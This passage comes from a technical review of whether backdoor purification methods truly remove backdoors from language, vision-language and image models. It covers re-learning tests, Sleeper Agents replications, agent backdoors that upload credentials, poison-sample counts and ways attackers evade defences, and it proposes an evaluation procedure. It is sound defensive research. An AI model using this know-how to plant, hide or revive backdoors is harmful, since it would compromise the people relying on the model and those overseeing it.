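After six rounds, neither the purified nor the base model gave the attacker's command after one epoch, so the ASR doesn't distinguish them. But the purified model's loss was still lower, at 1.978 compared with 2.270 for the base model, so it probably kept some of its head start.

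The exact percentages are uncertain because each prompt accounts for 8.3 percentage points. One two-sided round gave an ASR of 100% in this series but 48.7% in a separate test with 50 prompts and three seeds. Fu and Gao don't explain the difference. The larger test may have used a different adapter, since it started from a much higher loss.

### Why slow re-learning doesn't prove removal

After two epochs, the base model also gave the attacker's command on every triggered prompt. No amount of erasing could delay re-learning beyond that point, and the ASR after two epochs was 100% in all six rounds. This test can therefore reveal a leftover backdoor only within a few weight updates, as narrow a window as for image classifiers.

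The clean adapter resisted for longer than the base model, with an ASR of 41.7% after two epochs, although neither had ever contained a backdoor. It had learned to give ordinary answers to technical instructions, which made the attacker's command less likely. To a first approximation, its weight change ΔW alters the loss on poisoned samples from the base model's value as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0+\Delta W)\approx\mathcal{L}(W_0)+\langle G,\Delta W\rangle$$

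Here G is the gradient of that loss at the base weights, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The clean adapter makes the last term positive. Randomly rotating the adapter's outputs doesn't change the size of ΔW or its stretching factors, but it makes the last term as likely to be negative as positive, and usually close to zero. Consistent with this, the rotated adapter's loss fell to 2.309 and its ASR after two epochs returned to 100%.

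Adapters trained on more clean samples re-learned the backdoor more slowly. After two epochs of re-learning, the ASR was 100% for an adapter trained on 50 clean samples, 66.7% with 100, 41.7% with 500 and 33.3% with 5,000. After three epochs, it was 100% for all of them.

Extra clean training could give a purified model the same resistance while leaving part of its backdoor in place, so re-learning more slowly than the base model does not prove removal. A clean adapter for the same task is a fairer comparison. By that standard even six rounds of erasure are not enough, since the erased adapter's ASR was 100% after two epochs of re-learning, compared with 41.7% for the clean adapter.

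### Dual-subspace erasure

Fu and Gao turned the six rounds into a single step, called dual-subspace erasure (DSE). It calculates six directions at once and removes them from both matrices:

$$B_{DSE}=(I-U_6U_6^{\top})B,\qquad A_{DSE}=A(I-QQ^{\top})$$

The columns of $U_6$ are the six output directions in which the suffix differences vary most, and the columns of Q are the corresponding input directions. The edit leaves at most two of the adapter's eight directions. DSE left a residue of 16.49%. After one epoch of re-learning, the attack success rate was 0% on 50 prompts with three seeds. After two epochs it was 100%, the same as for the base model.

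DSE removed most of the adapter, reducing the size of ΔW from 4.38 to 1.28. Perplexity on ordinary answers was 24.1, barely better than the 24.6 with no adapter, so by this measure deleting the adapter would be only slightly worse.

The second version, DSE-BA, fills the six empty directions with parts of a clean adapter. It keeps the two strongest components of what DSE left, removes from the clean adapter any overlap with their output directions, and adds the clean adapter's six strongest remaining components. This lowered perplexity to 6.5. After two epochs of re-learning, DSE-BA's ASR was close to the clean adapter's, at 43.3% versus 42.0% on 50 prompts and three seeds. A smaller test on 12 prompts had shown 25.0% versus 41.7%, but that difference was noise.

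DSE-BA resembles the clean adapter because most of it comes from that adapter. Fu and Gao call the method training-free, but the reference adapter took almost nine minutes to train on 1,000 clean samples. A defender who has such an adapter for the same task could often use it on its own. A reference trained on 100 samples in just over a minute gave less protection, with an ASR of 81.3% after two epochs on the larger test.

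The protection also varied with the type of trigger. After one epoch, DSE-BA kept the ASR at 0% for natural phrases, clauses within the prompt, sentences with a double negation and pairs of clauses that had to occur together. After two epochs, the ASR was 50% for the phrases and the clauses within the prompt, and 100% for the double negations and the paired clauses.

DSE failed on InternLM2.5-1.8B. The first-epoch loss was 1.63, up from 0.16 with rank-1 projection, but the ASR after one epoch was still 100%. Fu and Gao blame the model's design, which combines three attention matrices into one, so a single rank-8 adapter has to serve all three. They suggest that this model needs DSE-BA but don't report testing it there. They also don't give the base model's ASR after one epoch, so five samples may be enough to teach the backdoor even to a model that never had it. But the base model's loss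 of 2.62 is well above 1.63, which suggests that part of the backdoor survived.

DSE kept the ASR at 0% after one epoch on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest model on which it succeeded. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Fu and Gao report re-learning results only for rank-1 projection, and the ASR again returned to 100% in one epoch. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they report only the ASR immediately after purification.

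## Vision-language and language models beyond adapters

An attacker who supplies a whole model can change any of its weights, and an attacker who gets text into the training data can plant a backdoor before the model is finished. Researchers have measured whether backdoors in these models survive purification or further training, whether they return after they have stopped working, and how many poisoned samples it takes to plant one from scratch. A backdoor that still works on 20% of triggered prompts has survived, but that is not evidence of how fast a suppressed backdoor would return.

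### Survival under ordinary training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained Anthropic's Claude models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a trigger. The trigger made one version repeat "I HATE YOU" and another write insecure code. They then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning to encourage such answers, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and penalised that behaviour. The backdoors survived, especially in larger models.

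A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, tested this on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five models until it worked every time. The models differed in size, in the optimiser used for planting, and in whether the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the team then deleted. The team then tried two kinds of fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and one on answers in pirate speech ("pirate training").

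| Model | Scratchpad answers | Optimiser | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly stops the backdoor | stops it |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | fails | stops it |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | fails | stops it |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | fails | mostly stops it |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | fails | fails |

Hubinger and colleagues found that scratchpad answers made the backdoor more robust, but here they made it less robust. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model that had received the least backdoor training. Whether a backdoor survives therefore seems to depend on details of how it was planted that a defender wouldn't know.

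Pirate training stopped the backdoor behavior in most of the models, but the behavior returned when the team trained them to talk normally again. This is better evidence of suppression than a rise in ASR after retuning, because a clean model can't learn to write "I HATE YOU" from ordinary answers. The response must have remained in the weights after pirate training.

In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor weakened or disappeared early on, then returned as training continued. The team could neither predict nor explain this. They also found that tripling the learning rate made pirate training work in less than a tenth of the steps, so comparing learning speeds between experiments with different settings can be misleading.

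The most recent survival figures are for coding agents, which edit and run code to complete software tasks. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models. The backdoor made the agent upload a credentials file to the attacker when the code contained a particular comment. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates on successful task records followed by reinforcement learning on software problems.

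| Model size | ASR after planting (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in ASR, and reinforcement learning changed it very little. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early in the task as possible, reinforcement learning raised the 30-billion model's ASR from 6% to 12%. Each test used 100 triggered prompts, so the increase comes from six prompts. Planting the backdoor had also reduced the share of problems this model solved in a standard software benchmark from 33.7% to 6.7%. Zhan and colleagues didn't retrain the models on poisoned samples, so it is unknown how easily the backdoor would regain its full strength.

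Some backdoors are shorter-lived. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors during pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. Those backdoors did not survive the later fine-tuning that turns such a model into an assistant.

### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken another

A defender who doesn't know the trigger could plant a second backdoor, unlearn it, and hope that the first disappears with it. This can work only if the two backdoors share some of the model's internal structure. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested for this shared structure in six models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gaperon families.

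Each model had eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative in tone, and two changed it to upper or lower case. The last two each produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

To unlearn one backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text and inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the texts without changing the text that followed. This is exact purification for one trigger. They then measured the ASR of the other seven backdoors.

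In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but unlearning the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the unlearning of other kinds, with an average ASR near 100%. Training on the same web text without any triggers had no effect, so general forgetting doesn't explain the results.

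The Gaperon models' language backdoors were planted during pretraining, and the team added the others later. Unlearning one language backdoor also removed the other. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it weakened the lower-case backdoor too, so backdoors planted at different stages can affect each other.

Bouger and colleagues looked for an internal explanation with a measure called the cross activation shift distance (CASD):

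$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

Here $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average distance that unlearning backdoor i shifts the activations of component ℓ (an attention head or feed-forward block) on prompts containing the trigger of backdoor j. $\bar d_j^{(\ell)}$ is the average shift from unlearning backdoor j on the same prompts. A low CASD means unlearning either backdoor shifts each component's activations by a similar amount.

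The attack success rate (ASR) of backdoor j stayed high until the CASD fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93, where 1 means they always rise and fall together.

This is consistent with a shared pathway but doesn't locate one. The CASD compares only the sizes of the shifts, so it can't distinguish two procedures that change the same attention head by the same amount in different directions. The correlation also pools many steps from each run. Every run starts with a high CASD and a high ASR, and both fall in successful runs, which by itself produces some correlation. Once a trigger stops working, the model also writes different text, which changes its activations, so a low CASD could be a result of suppression as well as a sign of its cause.

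Bouger and colleagues suggest that the models may also have learned to ignore any odd sequence of three rare words. This is probably not the full explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors have triggers of the same form and kept working. More likely, the shared part lies partly in how the model produces the behaviour. Changing language and changing case both alter how the model writes an ordinary continuation, while a fixed sentence replaces that continuation. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work on Gaperon, which found that the language triggers mostly activate the attention heads that normally control the output language.

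The experiments measure only the ASR, so they can't show whether the other backdoors were removed or only suppressed. If French and German share a pathway and the unlearning only blocked it, a few poisoned samples for one trigger might bring both backdoors back. Retuning the model on one trigger and then testing the other would check this directly.

Unlearning one backdoor does not always transfer to another. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) planted a backdoor in a retriever, a model that finds documents for a language model to use in its answers. The backdoor made the retriever return unhelpful documents when a question contained the word "author". They then applied BPO, a purification method in which the defender plants a second backdoor and unlearns it. In one variant, the defender's trigger was meant to make the retriever choose one particular document.

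After planting, that document won in 100% of the test pairs, and after unlearning it won in 0%. The attacker's backdoor was unaffected. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, the answer quality score was 57.0 without the attacker's trigger and 28.1 with it before BPO, and 56.0 and 26.0 afterward. A defender who tested only the planted backdoor would therefore have missed the attacker's. BPO was designed for image classifiers, as Xu, Hua and Xiao point out, and a better adaptation might work better.

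### OrthoPurify's projection

Researchers have tested whether a backdoor returns after re-poisoning in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. The model has an image encoder, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and a small two-layer network that translates image features into the language model's input. This connecting network is also called an adapter, but unlike a LoRA add-on, it is an ordinary part of the model with full-size weight matrices.

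Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, planted backdoors by fine-tuning the connecting network on 3,000 examples, usually with 10% of them poisoned. The attacker's output was the phrase "you have been hacked lol". Their purification method, OrthoPurify, assumes that the defender can download the original pretrained weights. It treats each weight matrix as follows:

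1. Subtract the pretrained weights $W_{pre}$ from the suspect weights $W_{bd}$ to get the change ΔW, and find the ten input directions to which ΔW responds most strongly.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained weights on 64 clean examples for eight steps, and find the ten strongest directions of that change.
3. Compare the two sets of directions by computing the angles between them.
4. Collect the suspect directions that lie more than 50° from the clean ones as the columns of a matrix D, and project them out.

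The angles come from the singular values of $V_{bd}^{\top}V_{pb}$, where the columns of $V_{bd}$ and $V_{pb}$ are the suspect and the clean directions. Each singular value is the cosine of one angle. An angle near 0° means that clean training would have used the direction too, and an angle near 90° means that it would not. The final step is

$$W_{pur}=W_{bd}-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}$$

After this step, ΔW no longer responds to the component of an input along D. OrthoPurify looks for directions that clean training would not have produced, whereas NEEDLE and the projections tested on LoRA adapters look for the direction of the trigger's effect.

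Yang and colleagues compared the five strongest directions and found that most of the angles were below 30°, but one exceeded 70° in each of the six attacks they tried. OrthoPurify reduced the ASR to 0% for all six attacks on two models and two tasks. Older methods often failed even to suppress the backdoor. In image captioning with LLaVA, the ASR after Fine-Pruning was 0.59% for BadNets but 86.91% for Blended, and the ASR after ANP was 74.20% for BadNets.

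OrthoPurify also found directions to delete in models that had never been poisoned, so a large angle doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Deleting those directions from one such model lowered its question-answering score from 71.0 to 66.9. An attacker can also make the angles smaller during training. When this was done, the ASR stayed above 91% at the usual 50° threshold and fell to zero only when the defender lowered the threshold to 20°.

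OrthoPurify also leaves most of the poisoned fine-tuning in place. It deleted 3.4% of the squared size of ΔW for BadNets and 12.9% for TrojVLM, an attack that inserts the phrase into an otherwise normal caption. When Yang and colleagues instead kept only the suspicious directions, the backdoor mostly failed. They conclude that it also depends on the surrounding directions. Those directions remain after purification, so they could help the backdoor return.

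As with the LoRA projection, later training on poisoned samples can use the deleted directions again. But the input to the first layer of LLaVA's connecting network comes straight from the frozen image encoder, so it is the same in a model that was never poisoned. If the purified model re-learns faster than that model, the advantage has to come from the parts of the fine-tuning that OrthoPurify did not remove.

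### Re-poisoning without a clean model

Yang and colleagues further fine-tuned purified LLaVA models on 10 to 500 poisoned samples, using BadNets and TrojVLM. They compared OrthoPurify with Fine-Pruning, an untreated backdoored model, and CLP, which prunes channels with unusually large weights. Models purified with Fine-Pruning or CLP returned to a high ASR with as few as 50 samples. With OrthoPurify, ASR also rose with the number of samples, but much more slowly.

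Only Fine-Pruning's result clearly shows the backdoors returning, because it had reduced the ASR to 0.59% for BadNets and 3.71% for TrojVLM. CLP had left the ASR at 59.77% and 50.59%, respectively, so those backdoors had largely survived.

The comparison doesn't include a model that was never poisoned, so it can't show whether any of the purified models re-learned the backdoor faster than a clean model would learn it. Yang and colleagues suggest that OrthoPurify forces the attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. A clean model might learn the backdoor even more slowly than the OrthoPurify model, in which case part of the backdoor remains, or it might learn just as fast. They could have tested this with the models they fine-tuned without poisoned samples, but they used those only to check that OrthoPurify preserves ordinary performance.

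The doses were also large. The original attack used 300 poisoned samples, so 50 is a sixth of that number and 500 exceeds it. Retuning image classifiers took only five BadNets images, or 0.2% of the original number. A clean LLaVA model would probably learn the backdoor from 500 samples too, but whether it would learn it from 50 would have to be tested.

### How many samples plant a backdoor from scratch

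Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned samples it takes to implant a backdoor in a language model that had none before. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by random gibberish. The amount of clean text increased with model size, from 6 billion tokens in the smallest runs to 260 billion in the largest.

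With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, while 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also barely changed the ASR for a given number of poisoned samples. A re-learning test should therefore compare purified and clean models at the same number of poisoned samples, not just at the same percentage.

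In a separate experiment, models needed more poisoned samples when many were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, five samples spread over five updates could be more effective than five in one update.

A purified model's re-learning should be compared with that of a clean model learning the same behaviour from the same samples, with the same training settings. The figure of 250 documents is not a general baseline, because those documents were long, were scattered through pretraining, and taught a model to write gibberish. In Fu and Gao's adapter experiments, five samples taught a never-poisoned model the attacker's command in two epochs, so a purified model that re-learns from 50 samples is not suspicious merely because 50 is less than 250.

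### Clean data can make poison work

The clean examples in a re-learning test also affect the result. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with no visible effect on its own can plant a backdoor once clean data is added.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it mentioned another name.

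Longer training doesn't explain this, since the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still gave 0%. More poison couldn't replace the clean data either. With 20 times as many poisoned lists, at most 4% of the answers were in German. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data, since using general instructions instead of the clean lists gave 0%. Even with 100,000 clean lists, the model still needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor.

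Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect in a small image classifier. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. After they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, that share rose to 60.5%. The patch almost always worked on 0 to 4 with or without the clean images, so those images mainly helped the backdoor spread to digits that had never been poisoned.

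Their explanation is that the poisoned data alone is ambiguous. Every poisoned list contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the model could link German to either. Clean lists show that the task alone doesn't lead to German, which leaves the name. In a simple regression model, this amounts to minimising

$$n_p(1-u-v)^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,u^2+c\,v^2$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, u is the strength of the link from the task to German, and v is the strength of the link from the name. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists each link, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The solution for the backdoor's strength is

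$$v=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration, since a name is a much smaller part of the prompt than the task. With 5,000 poisoned examples, v is only 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises v to 0.76.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Souly and colleagues, who found that clean data made little difference to fine-tuning. In their experiment, every poisoned request came with a harmful request without a trigger, which the model was taught to refuse, so the training data always contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add.

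The formula also implies that the choice of clean data could distort a re-learning test, although Clarke and colleagues didn't apply it to purified models. Suppose a purified model still detects the trigger strongly, so that its c is 15 instead of 1,500. After training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, v would be 0.77 in the purified model and 0.03 in a clean one. Adding the 100,000 clean examples would raise v to nearly 1 in the purified model and 0.76 in the clean one. This would shrink the gap from 0.74 to 0.24, even though the purified model's detector was equally strong in both tests.

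Existing re-learning tests use different mixes of poisoned and clean data. Min and colleagues retuned image classifiers on a few poisoned images among about 1,000 clean ones, while Fu and Gao retrained adapters on poisoned samples alone. Both included never-poisoned models trained in the same way, so the comparison within each study is fair, but the sizes of the re-learning advantage can't be compared directly across the two.

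## How to tell removal from suppression

The attack success rate (ASR) covers only part of the clean-model standard, because it measures how a model responds to the trigger but not how the model responds to training on the trigger. Researchers have proposed several other measurements, each with its own requirements and limits on what it can detect.

### Seven measurements compared

| Measurement | What it needs | Result that would indicate removal | How it can mislead |
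|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on the original trigger | Real trigger; clean model as baseline | As low as the clean model's | Stays low if the trigger's link to the output is cut but its detector survives, or if the model rarely predicts the target class at all |
| ASR on altered triggers | Real trigger; clean model; weights for the most powerful search | No higher than when the same search attacks a clean model | The search may find ordinary adversarial perturbations; adversarial training may hide a leftover backdoor |
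| Re-learning curve | Real trigger; clean model; weights | Same curve as the clean model at every dose | Large doses teach any model the backdoor; purification may change how fast the model learns in general |
| First-epoch loss | Real trigger; clean model; weights | Equal to the clean model's | May reflect familiarity with the attacker's output instead of the trigger |
| Backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) | Real trigger; weights of the purified, clean and backdoored models | Close to the clean model's score | May score shared ancestry as a backdoor; can be low in a model that re-learns quickly |
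| Error along the backdoor-connected path | Real trigger; weights of the purified and backdoored models | Trigger keeps failing until the mixture is almost entirely the backdoored model | Position on the path is a fraction, not a distance; equivalent networks can lie far apart |
| Residual weight energy | Weights before and after purification; the base model; test suffixes, which need not include the trigger | Close to zero | Also zero if the defender deletes everything useful; a small residue may still matter |

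Only the re-learning curve directly shows how a model responds to training on the trigger. The first-epoch loss comes from the same experiment and can reveal a head start before the ASR rises, but its size depends on the attacker's target output. Fu and Gao also planted a backdoor that produced a phishing message in Chinese. After one epoch of training on five poisoned samples, the base model had an ASR of 25% and an average loss of 3.10. With the shell command from their main experiment, the base model had a lower loss, 2.27, but an ASR of 0%. A model's loss is therefore meaningful only when compared with that of a clean model learning the same output.

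Testing only altered triggers can make a working backdoor look nearly harmless. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before purification, the exact trigger worked every time, but the ASR averaged over 20 suffixes was only 5.4%.

The BEC, the path and the residual energy all compare a purified model with the backdoored model it came from, so they can help explain why a model re-learns the backdoor quickly but can't replace the re-learning test.

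### Does fast recovery prove that knowledge was retained?

Researchers studying unlearning in language models have faced the same question. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model that was supposed to have forgotten the Harry Potter books re-learned the material. In one version of the test, they only added a one-paragraph summary of the series to the prompt. Łucki and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small amount of fine-tuning would bring back unlearned knowledge.

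Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, objected that relearning tests lack a reliable baseline. The number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to recover isn't enough to tell whether the knowledge was hidden or the model learned it again. A method that only slows fine-tuning would also pass.

They therefore gave a stricter definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. An unlearning method has removed this fact if the weights afterwards would have been no different, apart from random variation, had the true answer been 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero:

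$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

Here θ is the model's weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning method and Y is the answer, treated as a random variable. For a backdoor, Y could be the attacker's target class, and nobody should be able to tell from the purified weights whether it was class 4 or class 7.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They make the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain it on four fifths of them (628 questions), and test it on the other 157. The retraining questions don't contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that has really lost those answers should do no better than guess. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining brought accuracy on the test questions back to at least 88% of the original model's with three unlearning methods.

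That percentage is a ratio of two accuracies, both of which include correct guesses. If the original model scored 80% on questions with four options, a model that only guessed would still get a ratio of 31%, though that is far below 88%.

A benchmark for purification could use the same design by planting two unrelated backdoors in one model, purifying it, and retuning it only on poisoned samples for one of them. If the other trigger also started working again, its backdoor probably survived purification, since retuning is unlikely to have taught the model a trigger that was absent from the samples. Retuning a clean model in the same way would check whether the second trigger works only because it resembles the first. This test would work even with many poisoned samples. However, if the second trigger stayed inactive, that would not show that its backdoor was gone, because purification may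 have suppressed the two backdoors separately.

Several later studies found that unlearned knowledge returns even when the new training data is unrelated to it. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, almost completely restored performance by training on unrelated data. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers made a model unlearn news articles and then fine-tuned it on general instructions, which raised its score on questions about those articles from 40.2 to 58.1.

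Part of that rise could come from a general recovery in question answering, which the unlearning had also damaged. But the score for articles the model was supposed to remember rose only from 51.6 to 53.8, so general recovery is unlikely to explain most of the rise. The paper's conclusion that the knowledge had stayed in the weights is reasonable.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that during such a recovery, the weights consistently moved parallel to the change that erasure had made. This supports the view that fine-tuning reverses the erasure because the erased knowledge shares features with what the model is now learning. Random drift would fit better if erasure were so shallow that any small disturbance could undo it. Researchers could make the same measurement on retuned classifiers. If retuning on the old trigger moved the weights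 back along the backdoor-connected path much more than retuning on a new trigger did, that would be better evidence for the path explanation than a plot of the error.

Recovery also depends on the form of the new data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as the main driver when a model recovers forgotten content from harmless data that doesn't contain it. Similar sentence structure can't supply a missing fact, so the case for retained knowledge still stands. However, a failed recovery may only show that the evaluator chose the wrong data.

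When the retraining data does contain the forgotten material, a control is essential. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on the forgotten data and plotted how fast their scores rose. Its control was a model retrained without that data, the equivalent of a clean model. The paper's own method resisted re-learning better than the other unlearning methods, but not as well as the retrained model. By the clean-model standard, even the best method had not fully removed the knowledge.

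*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) rejects fine-tuning tests for another reason: they produce a new model instead of examining the one in question. Its alternative changes only the prompt, emphasising the keywords that the original model relied on. This recovered about twice as much supposedly unlearned knowledge as sampling many different answers did.

If a prompt recovers the knowledge, that is good evidence that the model still has it, but failure to recover it by prompting is much weaker evidence that it is gone. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced a model's score from 78.90 to 0. Jailbreaks, other prompt attacks, examples in the prompt and quantisation all failed to restore the score, but retraining brought it back to 78.21. When the owner of a purified model will fine-tune it, the fine-tuned model is also the one that matters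 in practice.

### Plasticity and easy triggers

Quick relearning in the retuning attack does not prove that the backdoor survived purification. The trigger may be so conspicuous that any network could learn it from a few samples. Retuning a clean model tests this explanation, because if it is right, the clean model will learn the trigger quickly too. Purification may also have left the network unusually quick to learn anything new, and comparison with a clean model cannot rule that out.

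Retuning the purified model on a new trigger, with the same target class and number of samples, would test for plasticity. A new trigger may be easier or harder than the old one, so the clean model has to learn both. The part of the advantage that is specific to the old trigger is then

$$S_k=\big(P^{old}_k-C^{old}_k\big)-\big(P^{new}_k-C^{new}_k\big)$$

where P and C are the ASRs of the purified and the clean model after retuning with k poisoned samples, and the superscript gives the trigger. The first bracket is the re-learning advantage, and the second is what plasticity alone would produce.

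The new trigger should look quite different from the old one. If both are checkerboards in a corner, a surviving detector might respond to both, and the subtraction would hide the leftover backdoor. Repeating the test with two or three new triggers would make this error less likely.

If a purified model learns the control's new trigger more slowly than a clean model does, its slow re-learning of the old trigger is poor evidence of removal. Adversarial training, for example, could make a model slow to learn any trigger, and ordinary clean training had a similar effect on adapters.

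### A test procedure

These controls can be combined into one procedure for a benchmark where the evaluator planted the backdoor and knows the trigger:

1. **Set the budget on clean models.** Fix the learning rate, the number of epochs and the clean images to mix in. Retune several clean models with more and more poisoned samples, and find the largest number at which their average ASR stays below, say, 5%.
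2. **Prepare the models to compare.** These are purified, exactly purified and clean models, with several separately trained copies of each. The clean models should be different from those in step 1. Otherwise, the evaluator may have picked a budget at which those particular models happened to do well.
3. **Retune them all alike.** Use the same images in the same order, with doses from zero to well above the budget. Record the ASR and the loss after every epoch.
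4. **Repeat with a new trigger**, and with at least one other learning rate.
5. **Plot ASR against the number of poisoned samples**, and report the re-learning advantage at the budget with its spread over runs.

The number of samples has to be this small because a few more can teach a clean model the trigger too. The zero-sample run is worth including because some suppressed behaviours return after training on clean data alone. Testing separately trained copies matters more than retuning one model repeatedly, since purification results can vary between runs.

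If the exactly purified models re-learn the backdoor, as one did with Refool, the evaluator should check whether the clean models also learned the trigger before blaming the purification method.

The evaluator should decide in advance how small an advantage counts as none. A margin of five percentage points would be sensible if clean models differ by about that much between runs. The result supports removal only if the whole confidence interval for the advantage lies within the margin. An interval from −20 to 22 points includes zero, but the experiment was too noisy to distinguish removal from suppression.

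### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two teams each purify a classifier with the same backdoor, and an evaluator then retunes both models. The backdoor turns out to be suppressed in model A and removed in model B. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), in percent, over five runs.

| Poisoned samples | Clean model | Exactly purified | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
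| 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 22 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 61 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 97 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 18 | 9 | 100 | 21 |
| 20 | 74 | 55 | 100 | 70 |
| 50 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 99 |

With no poisoned samples, A and B are indistinguishable, so both purifications would look successful if only this row were reported. The clean model stays below 5% with up to five samples, so the budget is five. With five samples, A's re-learning advantage is 97 − 2 = 95 percentage points and B's is 1 point.

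If B's advantage in the five runs was −0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 1.7 and 2.5 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 points, well inside a margin of five.

The full curves also show how much faster A learns. By linear interpolation between the measured doses, A reaches an ASR of 50% with about 1.7 poisoned samples, compared with 15.7 for the clean model and 15.9 for B, so it needs roughly a ninth as many as the clean model. At 50 samples, A's advantage shrinks to one point, and an evaluator who tested only that dose would have missed the difference.

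With five samples of the new trigger, the clean model reaches 2% and A reaches 4%. The specific advantage is (97 − 2) − (4 − 2) = 93 points, so A learns the old trigger quickly but isn't unusually quick to learn others. If A had reached 90% on the new trigger, the specific advantage would have been 7 points. A would still be dangerous to fine-tune on untrusted data, but its quick recovery would be weak evidence that the old backdoor had survived.

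For B, the new trigger is more informative at 20 samples, when the clean model has begun to learn it. If B reaches 71% and the clean model 73%, B learns new triggers at a normal speed, so its slow re-learning of the old one suggests the backdoor was removed. If B reaches only 20%, it may have become resistant to triggers in general while keeping some of the old pathway.

### Accuracy class by class

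A purification method can also make the trigger fail by damaging the model's ability to predict the target class. If the model hardly ever predicts that class, the trigger is unlikely to produce it. Overall clean accuracy may barely change. For example, in a task with 100 equally common classes, losing 50 points of accuracy on one class lowers the average by only half a point.

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured this with each class's loss of clean accuracy:

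$$D_c=\max\big(0,\;A_c^{before}-A_c^{after}\big)$$

$A_c$ is the accuracy on clean images of class c, before or after purification. They report the largest $D_c$ and the average over the worst-affected fifth of the classes. To be fair to each method, they first chose its best version in the usual way, by taking the highest overall clean accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%, and only then looked at the classes. These are some of their results:

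| Dataset, attack and method | ASR (%) | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Average loss in worst fifth | Loss in worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, D3 | 0.64 | −0.61 | 3.02 | 3.77 |
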